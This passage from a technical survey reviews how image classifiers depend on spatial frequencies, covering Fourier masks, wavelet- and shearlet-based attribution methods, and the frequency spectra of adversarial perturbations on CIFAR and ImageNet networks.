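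Shortcuts can lower accuracy even on images like those used in training. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied images of tissue scans, fabrics and ground surfaces, where fine patterns matter more than outlines. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform. For ground surfaces, removing only the lowest component from the test images lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 28%. However, networks trained and tested without the lowest few components were up to 10% more accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%. A network can therefore rely heavily on a frequency band even when training and testing without that band would make it more accurate.

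Removing low frequencies also raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Şirin and colleagues filtered the test images after adding the fog, so the filter removed much of the fog as well as the shortcut. The gain is therefore not direct evidence that reliance on a band causes vulnerability to disturbances in it.

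## Measuring reliance on orientation, scale and location

Removing a band of frequencies from an image removes waves of every direction throughout the image. For example, one linear classifier might respond to eight vertical stripes and another to eight horizontal ones. If photographs contain equal amounts of both patterns, removing the frequencies around 8 cycles harms both classifiers equally, although a picket fence would disturb only the one that responds to vertical stripes. A Fourier heat map can distinguish the two classifiers, but each of its waves covers the whole image, so it can't show whether a network relies on fine detail in an animal's fur or in the grass behind it.

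### Learned Fourier masks

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, used gradient descent to find the waves that a trained network needs. They multiply each Fourier coefficient of an image $x$ by an entry of a mask $M$, transform the result back to pixels and give it to the network $\Phi$, whose weights stay fixed. The mask solves

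$$\min_M\ \sum_{x}\exp\Big(\big[L(\Phi(\bar x),y)-L(\Phi(x),y)\big]^2\Big)+\lambda\|M\|_1,\qquad \bar x=\mathcal F^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal F x)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $L$ is the classification loss. The exponential is 1 if the mask leaves the loss unchanged and about 55 if the loss moves by 2 in either direction. The sparsity penalty $\lambda\|M\|_1$ adds up the magnitudes of the mask's entries and pushes most of them to zero. The waves that remain are enough for the network to perform as it did on complete images. Like a filter, a mask can't reveal sensitivity to waves that photographs lack.

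The researchers used 6,644 grey images from five ImageNet classes and set aside 1,934 of them for validation and for learning the masks. They trained VGG11, a plain CNN, in five ways: ordinarily, adversarially with PGD, and on randomly rescaled, shifted or rotated images. The adversarially trained network's mask had more of its energy at low frequencies than the ordinary network's, and the change was uneven across directions. Training on rescaled images also moved reliance towards low frequencies, training on rotated images moved it towards high ones, and training on shifted images had a mixed effect.

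The low-frequency result agrees with the heat maps of Yin and colleagues. The unevenness across directions is less certain because it comes from a single network for each kind of training and from five classes whose objects may have edges in particular directions.

Karantzas and colleagues also learned a separate mask for each correctly classified image. These masks kept very few frequencies. The filtered images looked like patches of texture that people could not recognise, yet the network classified them as before. Images made from the discarded frequencies were easy for people to recognise, but the network's accuracy on them fell by about 45%. Since every image was correctly classified to begin with, about 55% still were, compared with about 20% expected from guessing among five classes. The discarded frequencies therefore also held usable information, so the frequencies kept by the mask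 were sufficient for classification but not necessary.

Karantzas and colleagues also found that a simple linear classifier could identify an image's class from its mask, and that masks learned on clean images restored the network's accuracy on adversarially perturbed copies. They conclude that each class has its own essential frequencies. But a mask may instead push any image towards the class it was trained on, because training uses the correct label and the objective allows entries above 1, which amplify waves. Applying the mask of one class to images of another would test this.

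### Orientation preferences and high-low frequency detectors

Horizons, walls and tree trunks give photographs more horizontal and vertical structure than diagonal, which could make a network treat directions unequally. Henderson and Serences tested this in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics* (2021). They trained the CNN VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures that were upright or rotated by 22.5° or 45°. Each network was best at distinguishing orientations close to those most common in its training images, which were horizontal and vertical for the upright pictures. A preference built into the architecture, for instance by the square pixel grid, would have stayed at the same orientations however the training images were rotated.

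Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, that the sensitivity of object-recognition networks follows the statistics of images. They proved that gradient descent tends to make networks more sensitive to common features. This fits the kernel calculation for linear networks, which first learn the directions along which the data vary most. Both studies concern how finely networks distinguish orientations, so they don't establish that networks are easier to attack along horizontal and vertical waves.

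Single units inside a network can be more specific. InceptionV1, a CNN that Google introduced in 2014, has edge detectors in its early layers that resemble Gabor patterns. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units a few layers later that each respond to a curved outline in one orientation and together cover all orientations.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes units in the same network that respond when one side of their image patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or coarse. This often happens where an object in focus meets a blurred background, so these units can help locate a border even where there is no sharp outline. Fourier magnitudes can't describe what the units respond to, because rotating an image by 180° leaves every magnitude the same but moves the fine detail to the opposite side.

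### Attribution on a two-by-two patch

Attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to one prediction. Most score pixels, but some score the coefficients of wavelets, which are localised basis functions. This gives each contribution a location, a scale and a rough orientation.

As an example, a two-by-two patch has pixel values 0.9 and 0.1 in its top row and 0.7 and 0.3 in its bottom row. Its Haar transform has four coefficients, each of which is half the sum of the pixels with a plus or minus sign on each pixel. Suppose that the classifier's output $f$ is the sum of the left column minus the sum of the right column, $0.9+0.7-0.1-0.3=1.2$.

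| Coefficient | Signs, top row | Signs, bottom row | Value | Gradient of $f$ | Value × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | + + | + + | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | + − | + − | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Horizontal edge | + + | − − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal | + − | − + | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient with respect to the pixels has magnitude 1 everywhere, so a map of the magnitudes would be uniform. The gradient with respect to the wavelet coefficients attributes the whole output to one vertical edge. In a larger image, each patch has its own coefficients, which indicate location, and repeating the transform on the patch averages gives coefficients for coarser scales.

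The gradient column corresponds to the noise test in the previous section, and the last column to the filtering test. In photographs, coarse coefficients are usually much larger than fine ones, so a method based on removal tends to give coarse scales more importance.

### CartoonX and ShearletX

CartoonX searches for a small set of wavelet coefficients that preserves a prediction. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, define it by

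$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^k}\ \mathbb E_v\Big[d\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(\mathcal W^{-1}(s\odot z+(1-s)\odot v))\big)\Big]+\lambda\|s\|_1$$

Here $z$ holds the image's $k$ wavelet coefficients, $\mathcal W^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into pixels, and $d$ measures the change in the network's output probabilities. Wherever the mask $s$ is below 1, noise $v$ replaces part of the coefficient. The noise has the same mean and spread as the image's coefficients at that scale. The search starts with a mask of ones and takes 2,000 gradient steps, each averaged over 64 draws of noise. On the patch above, with zeros in place of noise, the mask could keep only the vertical edge and still give 1.2, while no set of fewer than four pixels gives exactly 1.2.

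To test faithfulness, the researchers ranked the coefficients of 100 random ImageNet pictures by importance, kept the highest-ranked ones and randomised the rest. When few coefficients remained, CartoonX changed the network's output less than the pixel methods did. Randomly chosen wavelet coefficients did no better than randomly chosen pixels, so the wavelet basis alone doesn't explain the advantage. But CartoonX, unlike most of its competitors, is trained to minimise almost exactly the quantity that the test measures.

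One coarse wavelet can fill a large area for the price of a single mask entry, so a blurred region may remain in a CartoonX picture because it is cheap and not because it matters. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, addressed this with ShearletX, which replaces wavelets with shearlets and adds a penalty on the brightness that remains:

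$$\max_m\ \mathbb E_u\Big[\Phi_c\big(\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot \mathcal S x+(1-m)\odot u)\big)\Big]-\lambda_1\|m\|_1-\lambda_2\big\|\mathcal S^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal S x)\big\|_1$$

$\Phi_c$ is the probability of the predicted class, $\mathcal S$ the shearlet transform, $m$ the mask and $u$ the noise. A version called WaveletX uses the same objective with wavelets. The shearlet transform produces 49 coefficients per pixel, compared with one for wavelets, and an explanation takes 54 seconds with shearlets and 8 with wavelets.

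Masks can also create evidence that wasn't in the original image. For example, a pixel mask with no smoothness constraint can draw the outline of a barn, which the network will recognise. Kolek and colleagues present a theorem that masking shearlet coefficients creates no new edges in a continuous image. At an edge, the coefficients shrink slowly as the scale becomes finer. Elsewhere they shrink fast, and the mask can't slow this down because it only multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1.

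The printed proof has a gap. It assumes that the masked coefficients are the shearlet coefficients of the masked image, but with 49 coefficients per pixel, most sets of masked coefficients don't belong to any image. The conclusion may still hold, but proving it needs a further argument. The corresponding proof for wavelets doesn't have this problem, because it uses an orthonormal basis, in which every set of coefficients belongs to exactly one image.

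The experiments support the theorem. The hallucination score is the number of edge pixels that are in the explanation but not in the original image, divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. On 500 ImageNet pictures, ShearletX and WaveletX scored somewhat higher than very smooth pixel masks, which create almost no new edges, and far lower than unconstrained pixel masks. ShearletX beat the smooth masks and WaveletX on a conciseness-preciseness score, which is the share of class probability retained divided by the share of image information retained.

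In a separate test on 50 images, the researchers restored the most important shearlet coefficients first. The class probability initially rose faster than with any competing method. It then collapsed because the mask sets most of the other coefficients to zero and so doesn't rank them.

These methods have mainly given insight into individual mistakes by ordinary networks. CartoonX turned an image of a man holding a dog, which the network had labelled "diaper", into what looks like a man holding a baby. ShearletX brought out what looks like an iron in a misclassified image of a football. Such pictures suggest a cause but don't prove it, because the optimisation selects whatever keeps the label, and deleting real edges can make a dog resemble a baby even if no new edges appear.

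### Sobol indices on wavelet coefficients

The wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM) needs only the network's outputs and ranks every region of the wavelet transform. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, lay a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the transform, multiply the coefficients in each cell by a random number and record how the class score $f$ varies. A cell's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance that involves that cell, either alone or together with others:

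$$S_{T_k}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(A)-f(C^{(k)}))^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

$A$ is a random mask, and $C^{(k)}$ is the same mask with a new random number in cell $k$. For the patch above, the vertical edge has an index of 1 and the other coefficients have an index of 0. The pixels have indices of 0.58, 0.01, 0.35 and 0.06. With the paper's setting of eight random masks, one image requires 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 runs of the network.

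In a photograph of a fox, WCAM showed that both fur-sized detail and the outline contributed at the ear, but only the outline contributed at the hind leg. A pixel map would have marked both places without showing this difference.

The main faithfulness test was μ-Fidelity. It removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in class probability with the importance that the method had given to each set. The scores come from 100 ImageNet pictures:

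| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCAM | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| WCAM summed over scales | 0.016 | −0.037 | 0.020 | −0.016 |
| Sobol indices of pixel regions | 0.095 | 0.108 | −0.036 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.137 | 0.112 | 0.130 | 0.134 |

The advantage disappears after summing over scales, so it comes from the information about scale. This information makes the explanation richer, but it also makes the task easier. Removing coarse coefficients destroys most of an image and would worsen almost any network's performance, so a method can score well by ranking coarse scales first.

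Two other tests gave mixed results. The deletion test removes features one by one, starting with the most important, and averages the class probability along the way, so a lower score is better. WCAM did better than every competitor on ResNet-50 (0.017 against 0.071 for the next best) but worse than the best competitor on VGG16 (0.107 against 0.041). The insertion test adds features to a blank image in the same order, so a higher score is better. WCAM's scores ranged from 0.150 on VGG16 to 0.737 on EfficientNet.

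Kasmi and colleagues used WCAM to compare ordinary networks with networks trained adversarially or on augmentations designed for robustness. Both kinds of robust network relied more on coarse scales than the ordinary networks did. The researchers summarised each prediction as a list of importances by scale and direction, then compared the lists for 50 pictures in each of 20 classes. The lists for two pictures of the same class differed as much, on average, as those for two random ImageNet pictures.

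This may be compatible with the class-specific Fourier masks, despite the apparent contradiction, because the methods measure different things. A Fourier mask has an entry for every wave and is trained with the label, while WCAM's list has only about a dozen numbers. A class could depend on a few particular waves even if its pictures vary widely in overall scale.

A fixed grid becomes coarser as images grow, so small pieces of evidence can disappear inside a cell. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) proposes a method for very large images, such as those used in pathology. The method searches from large regions to small ones, refining only some of them, and fits a sparse combination of Haar wavelets to rank the regions that the search left unresolved. The amount of computation depends on how many regions need refinement.

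### Gradients with respect to wavelet coefficients

If the network's gradients are available, one backward pass scores every coefficient. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, do this with the wavelet attribution method (WAM). Its basic score is the gradient column of the patch example:

$$\gamma(z)=\left|\frac{\partial f_c(\mathcal W^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|$$

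where $f_c$ is the score of class $c$. Because single gradients fluctuate, the paper uses two averaged versions. WAM-SG averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. WAM-IG averages it along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the coefficients:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{IG}}=(z-z_0)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_c\big(\mathcal W^{-1}(z_0+\alpha(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z}\,d\alpha$$

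Here $z_0$ holds the coefficients of the blank image. The scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the real and blank images, as the last column of the patch example adds up to 1.2. This holds for every wavelet, including the Haar wavelet used in that example, because each wavelet's inverse transform of a digital image is a fixed matrix. According to the paper, it holds for smooth wavelets but not for Haar, but that restriction is unnecessary.

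On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the mean scores over three CNNs and one ViT were:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μ-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM-SG | 0.539 | 0.153 | 0.386 | 0.213 |
| WAM-IG | 0.473 | 0.099 | 0.373 | 0.171 |
| GradCAM (a coarse map from inner layers) | 0.406 | 0.299 | 0.107 | 0.164 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
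| SmoothGrad on pixels | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.009 | 0.222 |

WAM leads clearly on insertion minus deletion, which the paper calls faithfulness, but not on μ-Fidelity. Much of the lead may come from the wavelet basis, because a few hundred coarse wavelets form a blurred but recognisable picture, while a few hundred scattered pixels on black look like noise to any network. Adding the wavelet coefficients in order of size, without using the network to rank them, would show how much the gradients contribute.

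The researchers then added up WAM-IG's importances at each scale for an ordinary ResNet and three adversarially trained ones, again over 1,000 pictures. The ordinary network relied more on fine scales. Researchers using three different methods, learned Fourier masks, WCAM and WAM, have thus all found that adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies. Kasmi and colleagues suggest using such scale profiles to assess robustness without further experiments. But they compared only finished networks, and a profile can't replace testing a network with an attack. For example, the function $\sin(200b)$ of average brightness, discussed earlier, relies only on the coarsest scale yet is extremely fragile.

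The profile also depends partly on the pictures. As the researchers reset more of a ResNet-18's layers to their initial values, WAM-IG's explanations changed less than WAM-SG's. They attribute this to a bias toward low frequencies in untrained networks. A simpler possibility is that WAM-IG multiplies by the coefficients, which are largest at coarse scales regardless of the network. Comparing different networks' profiles on the same pictures is therefore informative, but a single network's profile is hard to interpret.

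### What depends on the basis

Changing from one orthonormal basis to another preserves the length of the gradient. In the patch example, the squared entries add up to 4 in both pixels and wavelets, but the sum of magnitudes falls from 4 in pixels to 2 in wavelets. Every method that rewards sparsity therefore depends on the basis. If a classifier responded only to the top left pixel, its gradient would be sparser in pixels, with one nonzero pixel entry but four equally large wavelet coefficients.

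Kasmi and colleagues argue that the importance of a given scale at a given place does not depend on the wavelet, although its interpretation as an edge or a texture does. As evidence, they report that Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets gave the same insertion and deletion scores on photographs to eight decimal places. The claim can only be approximately true, because different wavelets divide the spectrum differently. They also produce different partial pictures during insertion, so the scores should differ at least slightly, and the test may not have changed the wavelet as intended. With CartoonX, most wavelets gave similar explanations, but Haar produced pictures made of large squares.

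Wavelet coefficients also depend on where an edge falls on the grid. In a row that reads 0, 0, 1, 1, both Haar pairs are uniform, so the edge appears only at the coarse scale. Shifting the edge one pixel left, to 0, 1, 1, 1, also produces a nonzero fine-scale coefficient. A network's apparent reliance on a scale can therefore change when the object moves by a pixel. Nondecimated wavelets avoid this by calculating coefficients at every position, but those coefficients are redundant.

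Of the three measurements, orientation depends most on the choice of basis. The diagonal Haar coefficient responds equally to both diagonals, so WCAM and WAM can't distinguish a left-leaning pattern from a right-leaning one, whereas shearlets can. Even three directions may carry useful information. In *Quaternion Nondecimated Wavelet Descriptors for Multiclass Breast Histology Classification* (2026), shuffling the diagonal, horizontal or vertical features between test images of tissue lowered balanced accuracy by 13.0, 12.3 and 11.0 percentage points respectively. However, the classifier takes designed wavelet features as its input, so the result is about how useful orientation is in these images, not what a deep network learns from pixels.

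*MorphoSHAP* (2026) attributes a prediction to shapes found in the image itself, rather than to elements of a fixed basis, and labels each shape with one of eight size levels according to the fraction of the image it covers. This removes the grid problem, but the units differ from image to image. A shape's area also does not indicate its frequency content, since even a large shape can have a sharp outline.

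### Adaptive wavelet distillation

The basis can also be learned from the network. Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, look for the wavelet in which a trained network's gradients are sparsest, then build a small predictive model from it. They adjust a low-pass filter $h$ to minimise

$$\frac1m\sum_i\|x_i-\hat x_i\|_2^2+\frac1m\sum_i W(h,g,x_i;\lambda)+\gamma\sum_i\Big\|\nabla_z f(\mathcal W^{-1}z)\big|_{z=\mathcal Wx_i}\Big\|_1$$

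The three terms have separate jobs:

- The reconstruction term compares each of the $m$ inputs $x_i$ with its reconstruction $\hat x_i$, so that the transform loses no information.
- The wavelet term $W$ keeps $h$ and the matching high-pass filter $g$ close to a valid orthogonal wavelet and, with strength $\lambda$, favours sparse coefficients.
- The interpretation term adds up the magnitudes of the network's gradients, the same quantity that falls from 4 to 2 in the patch example.

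The high-pass filter follows from the low-pass one by reversing its order and flipping every second sign. For Haar, $h=(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$ gives $g=(1/\sqrt2,\,-1/\sqrt2)$.

In a simulation, the researchers generated data from a known wavelet, trained a network on them and recovered nearly the same wavelet from two of three starting points. From the third, the wavelet also moved considerably closer to the known one. But they chose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to minimise the distance to the known wavelet, which nobody could do with real data.

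Their main application to images was cosmology. They trained a ResNet-18 on 100,000 simulated maps of the mass in the universe to predict the density of matter, distilled a wavelet from it, and used the central three-by-three parts of the resulting filters to count peaks in the maps:

| Model | Prediction error (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|
| Peak counts with the distilled wavelet | 1.029 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.156 |
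| Peak counts with the Roberts cross filter | 1.259 |
| Peak counts with the Laplace filter | 1.369 |
| Peak counts with a standard Daubechies wavelet | 1.569 |

*Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations* (Ha, Singh and Yu, 2021) describes a final model with only nine fitted parameters. Its filters are symmetric and resemble those that cosmologists had used to find peaks. In a second application, to fluorescence signals from living cells, a linear model on 30 distilled wavelet coefficients explained about 10% more of the variance than the recurrent network it came from.

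A model that outperforms its source can't be an exact copy of it, so the distilled wavelet may reveal more about the data than about how the network makes its predictions. The main comparisons are with fixed filters, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the network's gradients and how much from fitting a wavelet to the data. In the cosmology task, the share of coefficients with both a noticeable size and a noticeable gradient was almost the same for the distilled wavelet (61.0%) and the standard one (62.0%). Ha and colleagues leave natural-image classification to future work and expect it to need more than a single layer of wavelets.

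## The frequency content of adversarial perturbations

Researchers can examine the adversarial perturbation that an attacker adds to an image, as well as using filters, masks and attribution methods to describe the network. The perturbation spectrum is the distribution of the perturbation's energy over spatial frequencies.

Experiments have found effective adversarial perturbations at low and middle frequencies. For years before these experiments, a common view was that the perturbations' energy lies at high frequencies, since people rarely notice them and blurring sometimes removes them. Differences in the dataset, the size of the attack and the way the spectrum is plotted explain much of the disagreement.

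### Computing a perturbation spectrum

To compute the spectrum, researchers subtract each clean image from its adversarial version, take the Fourier transform of the difference, square the magnitudes and average them over many images. Some use the cosine transform instead, with similar results. Other choices, such as the size limit on the attack, affect the spectrum more.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, each step of PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Take a row of eight pixels where the gradient is a one-cycle wave of amplitude 1 plus a checkerboard of amplitude 0.3:

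| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.22 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −1.22 | −0.62 | −0.68 |
| $\ell_\infty$ step | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

An $\ell_2$ step is proportional to the gradient, so it has the same spectrum. The $\ell_\infty$ step does not:

| Wave | Share of energy, gradient and $\ell_2$ step | Share of energy, $\ell_\infty$ step |
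|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 85% | 85% |
| 2 cycles | 0% | 0% |
| 3 cycles | 0% | 15% |
| 4 cycles (checkerboard) | 15% | 0% |

Taking signs erased the checkerboard, to which the network does respond, and created a three-cycle wave that was not in the gradient. On a longer row, the sign of a single slow wave has 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the rest at higher odd multiples of it. PGD's many steps change the mixture, but many pixels usually end up at the limit, so some of this spreading remains. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that their $\ell_\infty$ attacks leak out of their intended band for this reason, while their $\ell_2$ attacks do not.

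Dividing the perturbation's spectrum by the image's introduces a second distortion. If the image's power falls as $1/f^2$, the division leaves the one-cycle wave of the $\ell_\infty$ step at 0.85 but multiplies the three-cycle wave by 9, to 1.32. The perturbation then seems to peak at three cycles, although 85% of its energy is at one. Both spectra are legitimate. The original spectrum shows where the attacker's energy goes, and the divided one shows which frequencies change most relative to the image's own power.

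The total energy in a frequency band depends on how many waves the band contains, as it does for photographs. In an image 224 pixels square, the disc of frequencies up to 40 cycles holds only 10% of the waves. A flat spectrum, like that of random noise, would therefore have 90% of its energy outside the disc, which a reader could easily mistake for a preference for high frequencies.

### The case for high frequencies

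The early evidence came largely from CIFAR-10. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compares 200 CIFAR-10 images with adversarial versions computed for VGG-19, a CNN. Every attack changed middle and high frequencies most, including black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's weights. But the paper measures change relative to the image's coefficients, which are typically smaller at high frequencies, so even a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies would look high-frequency.

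Yin and colleagues found such a flat spectrum. The perturbations of their ordinarily trained network had about equal energy at all frequencies and were high-frequency only compared with natural images. This difference explains why mild blurring or JPEG compression can remove much of a perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable. Removing high frequencies would not necessarily make a network robust, because an attacker may find other perturbations that work.

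### Low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that adversarial examples are more common among low-frequency patterns than among image patterns in general. A search restricted to low frequencies consistently found perturbations close to the best available, unless the frequency band was very narrow.

Restricting a search also makes it smaller, which alone could have helped. To separate the effect of frequency from that of search size, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency components. They tested ImageNet models from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. The low-frequency attacks always did better than the other restricted ones, so the size of the search does not explain their success.

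The unrestricted attack was stronger than the low-frequency attack against an ordinary network, but the low-frequency attack was often stronger against adversarially trained networks, where it was about as effective as against undefended ones. The most likely reason is that adversarial training had protected the networks against the kind of perturbation used in training but not against others. The result is therefore better evidence of gaps in those defences than of which frequencies ordinary networks are most sensitive to.

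The perturbations were also visible at the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel. Maiya and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet and found low-frequency perturbations that people could not see. Whether people notice a low-frequency attack therefore depends on its size as well as its frequency.

The advantage of low frequencies did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to its small images, which allow little variety in the spectrum.

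### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different spectra

Maiya and colleagues argue that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD, computed the gradient of the network's largest output with respect to the perturbation, and took the gradient's cosine transform. For an ordinary network, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version with 64×64-pixel images.

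They treat this gradient as proportional to the perturbation itself, which holds for a single $\ell_2$ step but not after taking signs, as the eight-pixel row shows. Using the gradient helps here because it shows the network's sensitivity without the extra waves that the sign adds. The published maps use histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness levels to make weak patterns visible, so they show which frequencies are stronger but not by how much.

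A more direct test gave results consistent with the maps. The researchers confined attacks to one frequency at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. High-frequency attacks were the most damaging for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but not on the two larger datasets. This difference between datasets also appeared with VGG-16 and with $\ell_2$ attacks, so neither the ResNet design nor the sign step can be its sole cause. The conference version, *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness* (2023), keeps the same conclusion.

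Resolution is a more serious rival explanation. Maiya and colleagues number 64 frequencies in the order JPEG uses for its blocks of eight by eight pixels. If their frequencies refer to such blocks, the lowest frequency above zero makes half a cycle every eight pixels, or 2 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image and 14 across an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. The highest frequency along a row makes 14 cycles across the CIFAR-10 image. Fourteen stripes on an object that fills the picture would then count as high-frequency in CIFAR-10 and low-frequency in ImageNet.

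The researchers also trained new networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and reported similar behaviour. Better evidence comes from CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's but belong to 100 classes. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) split PGD perturbations into low- and high-frequency parts with equal numbers of waves and added each part to clean images. The high-frequency part lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part lowered it more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Image size therefore can't explain the whole difference, and the classes the network has to distinguish probably matter too.

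*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) reverses the order of the frequencies in every CIFAR-10 image, so that coarse layout becomes fine detail and vice versa, while keeping the image size, labels and network the same. When the paper adversarially trained a DenseNet-121 on these images, the perturbations computed during training had nearly all their energy at high frequencies, unlike those computed with the original images. These were $\ell_2$ attacks, so the sign step cannot explain the difference. This is the strongest evidence that the data shape the spectrum, though it covers only perturbations made during adversarial training.

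*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) uses wavelets to compare clean and adversarial images band by band, for four CNNs and two attacks. The two versions differed most in the upper part of the low-frequency bands on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 alike, which complicates the simple contrast between datasets. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which falls most easily where the image has little energy. A perturbation with a flat spectrum should therefore lower it most in the highest band, so the result suggests that the perturbation's energy is concentrated below that band. But the energy was not neatly confined there, and neither other wavelets nor finer bands completely separated the perturbation from the image.

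### How adversarial training moves the spectrum

Adversarial training shifts the perturbations of CIFAR-10 networks from high frequencies towards low ones. Maiya and colleagues found a smaller change on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, where perturbation energy was already at low to middle frequencies and became more concentrated. When they confined attacks to single frequencies on those datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum. A shift away from high frequencies therefore can't explain in general why adversarial training works.

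The reversed images also show that the direction of the shift can change. Adversarial training on these images led to high-frequency perturbations because coarse layout had been moved to high frequencies. This fits the earlier kernel result, since adversarial training favours patterns with large eigenvalues, and those patterns are mostly high-frequency in the reversed images.

If relying on low frequencies were enough to make a network robust, training on blurred images should work as well as adversarial training. Huang, Lin and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on images from which they had removed the high frequencies. They then attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

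| Dataset and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.43% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, low-pass images | 92.03% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 81.98% | 51.69% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 74.95% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, low-pass images | 67.94% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 54.18% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary | 60.48% | 0.0% |
| TinyImageNet, low-pass images | 55.76% | 0.0% |
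| TinyImageNet, adversarial | 46.64% | 23.33% |

The networks trained on low-pass images gained almost no robustness. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the perturbations shifted to the frequency band the network had seen in training, which appeared as a visible square outline in their spectrum. A network can therefore be vulnerable without relying on high frequencies. However, the attack defeated both kinds of network completely, so it may have been too strong to reveal a small benefit.

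The adversarially trained network scored 57.8% on CIFAR-10 images reduced to the lowest eight-by-eight block of frequencies, compared with 45.3% for the network trained on low-pass images and 17.9% for the ordinary one. It had learned to make better use of very coarse information, as well as to ignore detail.

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a single linear layer on the internal features of a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to remove noise. The resulting CIFAR-10 classifier had low sensitivity at high frequencies, much like an adversarially trained network and unlike a standard one. It withstood small perturbations better than the standard network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive against larger ones. Judging by its frequency profile alone, one would have expected it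 to be much more robust.

Adversarial training on selected frequencies has worked better. Maiya and colleagues confined the training perturbations to one band at a time and found that networks became robust to attacks in that band, including low-frequency ones. This does not contradict the earlier finding that training with fog noise failed to protect against fog, because that noise was random and fog is not an adversarial perturbation. Networks trained on middle or high frequencies resisted attacks over a wider range of frequencies than those trained on low frequencies.

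The researchers then varied the weight given to low-frequency perturbations during training. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, more weight on low frequencies generally raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy, although on ImageNet robustness fell steeply at a weight of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed. Training has to cover the frequencies at which attacks succeed, which differ between datasets.

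### CNNs and vision transformers under attack

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) passed clean and adversarial images through the same low-pass filter and recorded the accuracy on each as they widened the filter step by step. For ordinary CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two accuracy curves were nearly identical at first. Accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the filter admitted the remaining frequencies. For ViTs, the curves separated earlier, with a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four kinds of attack.

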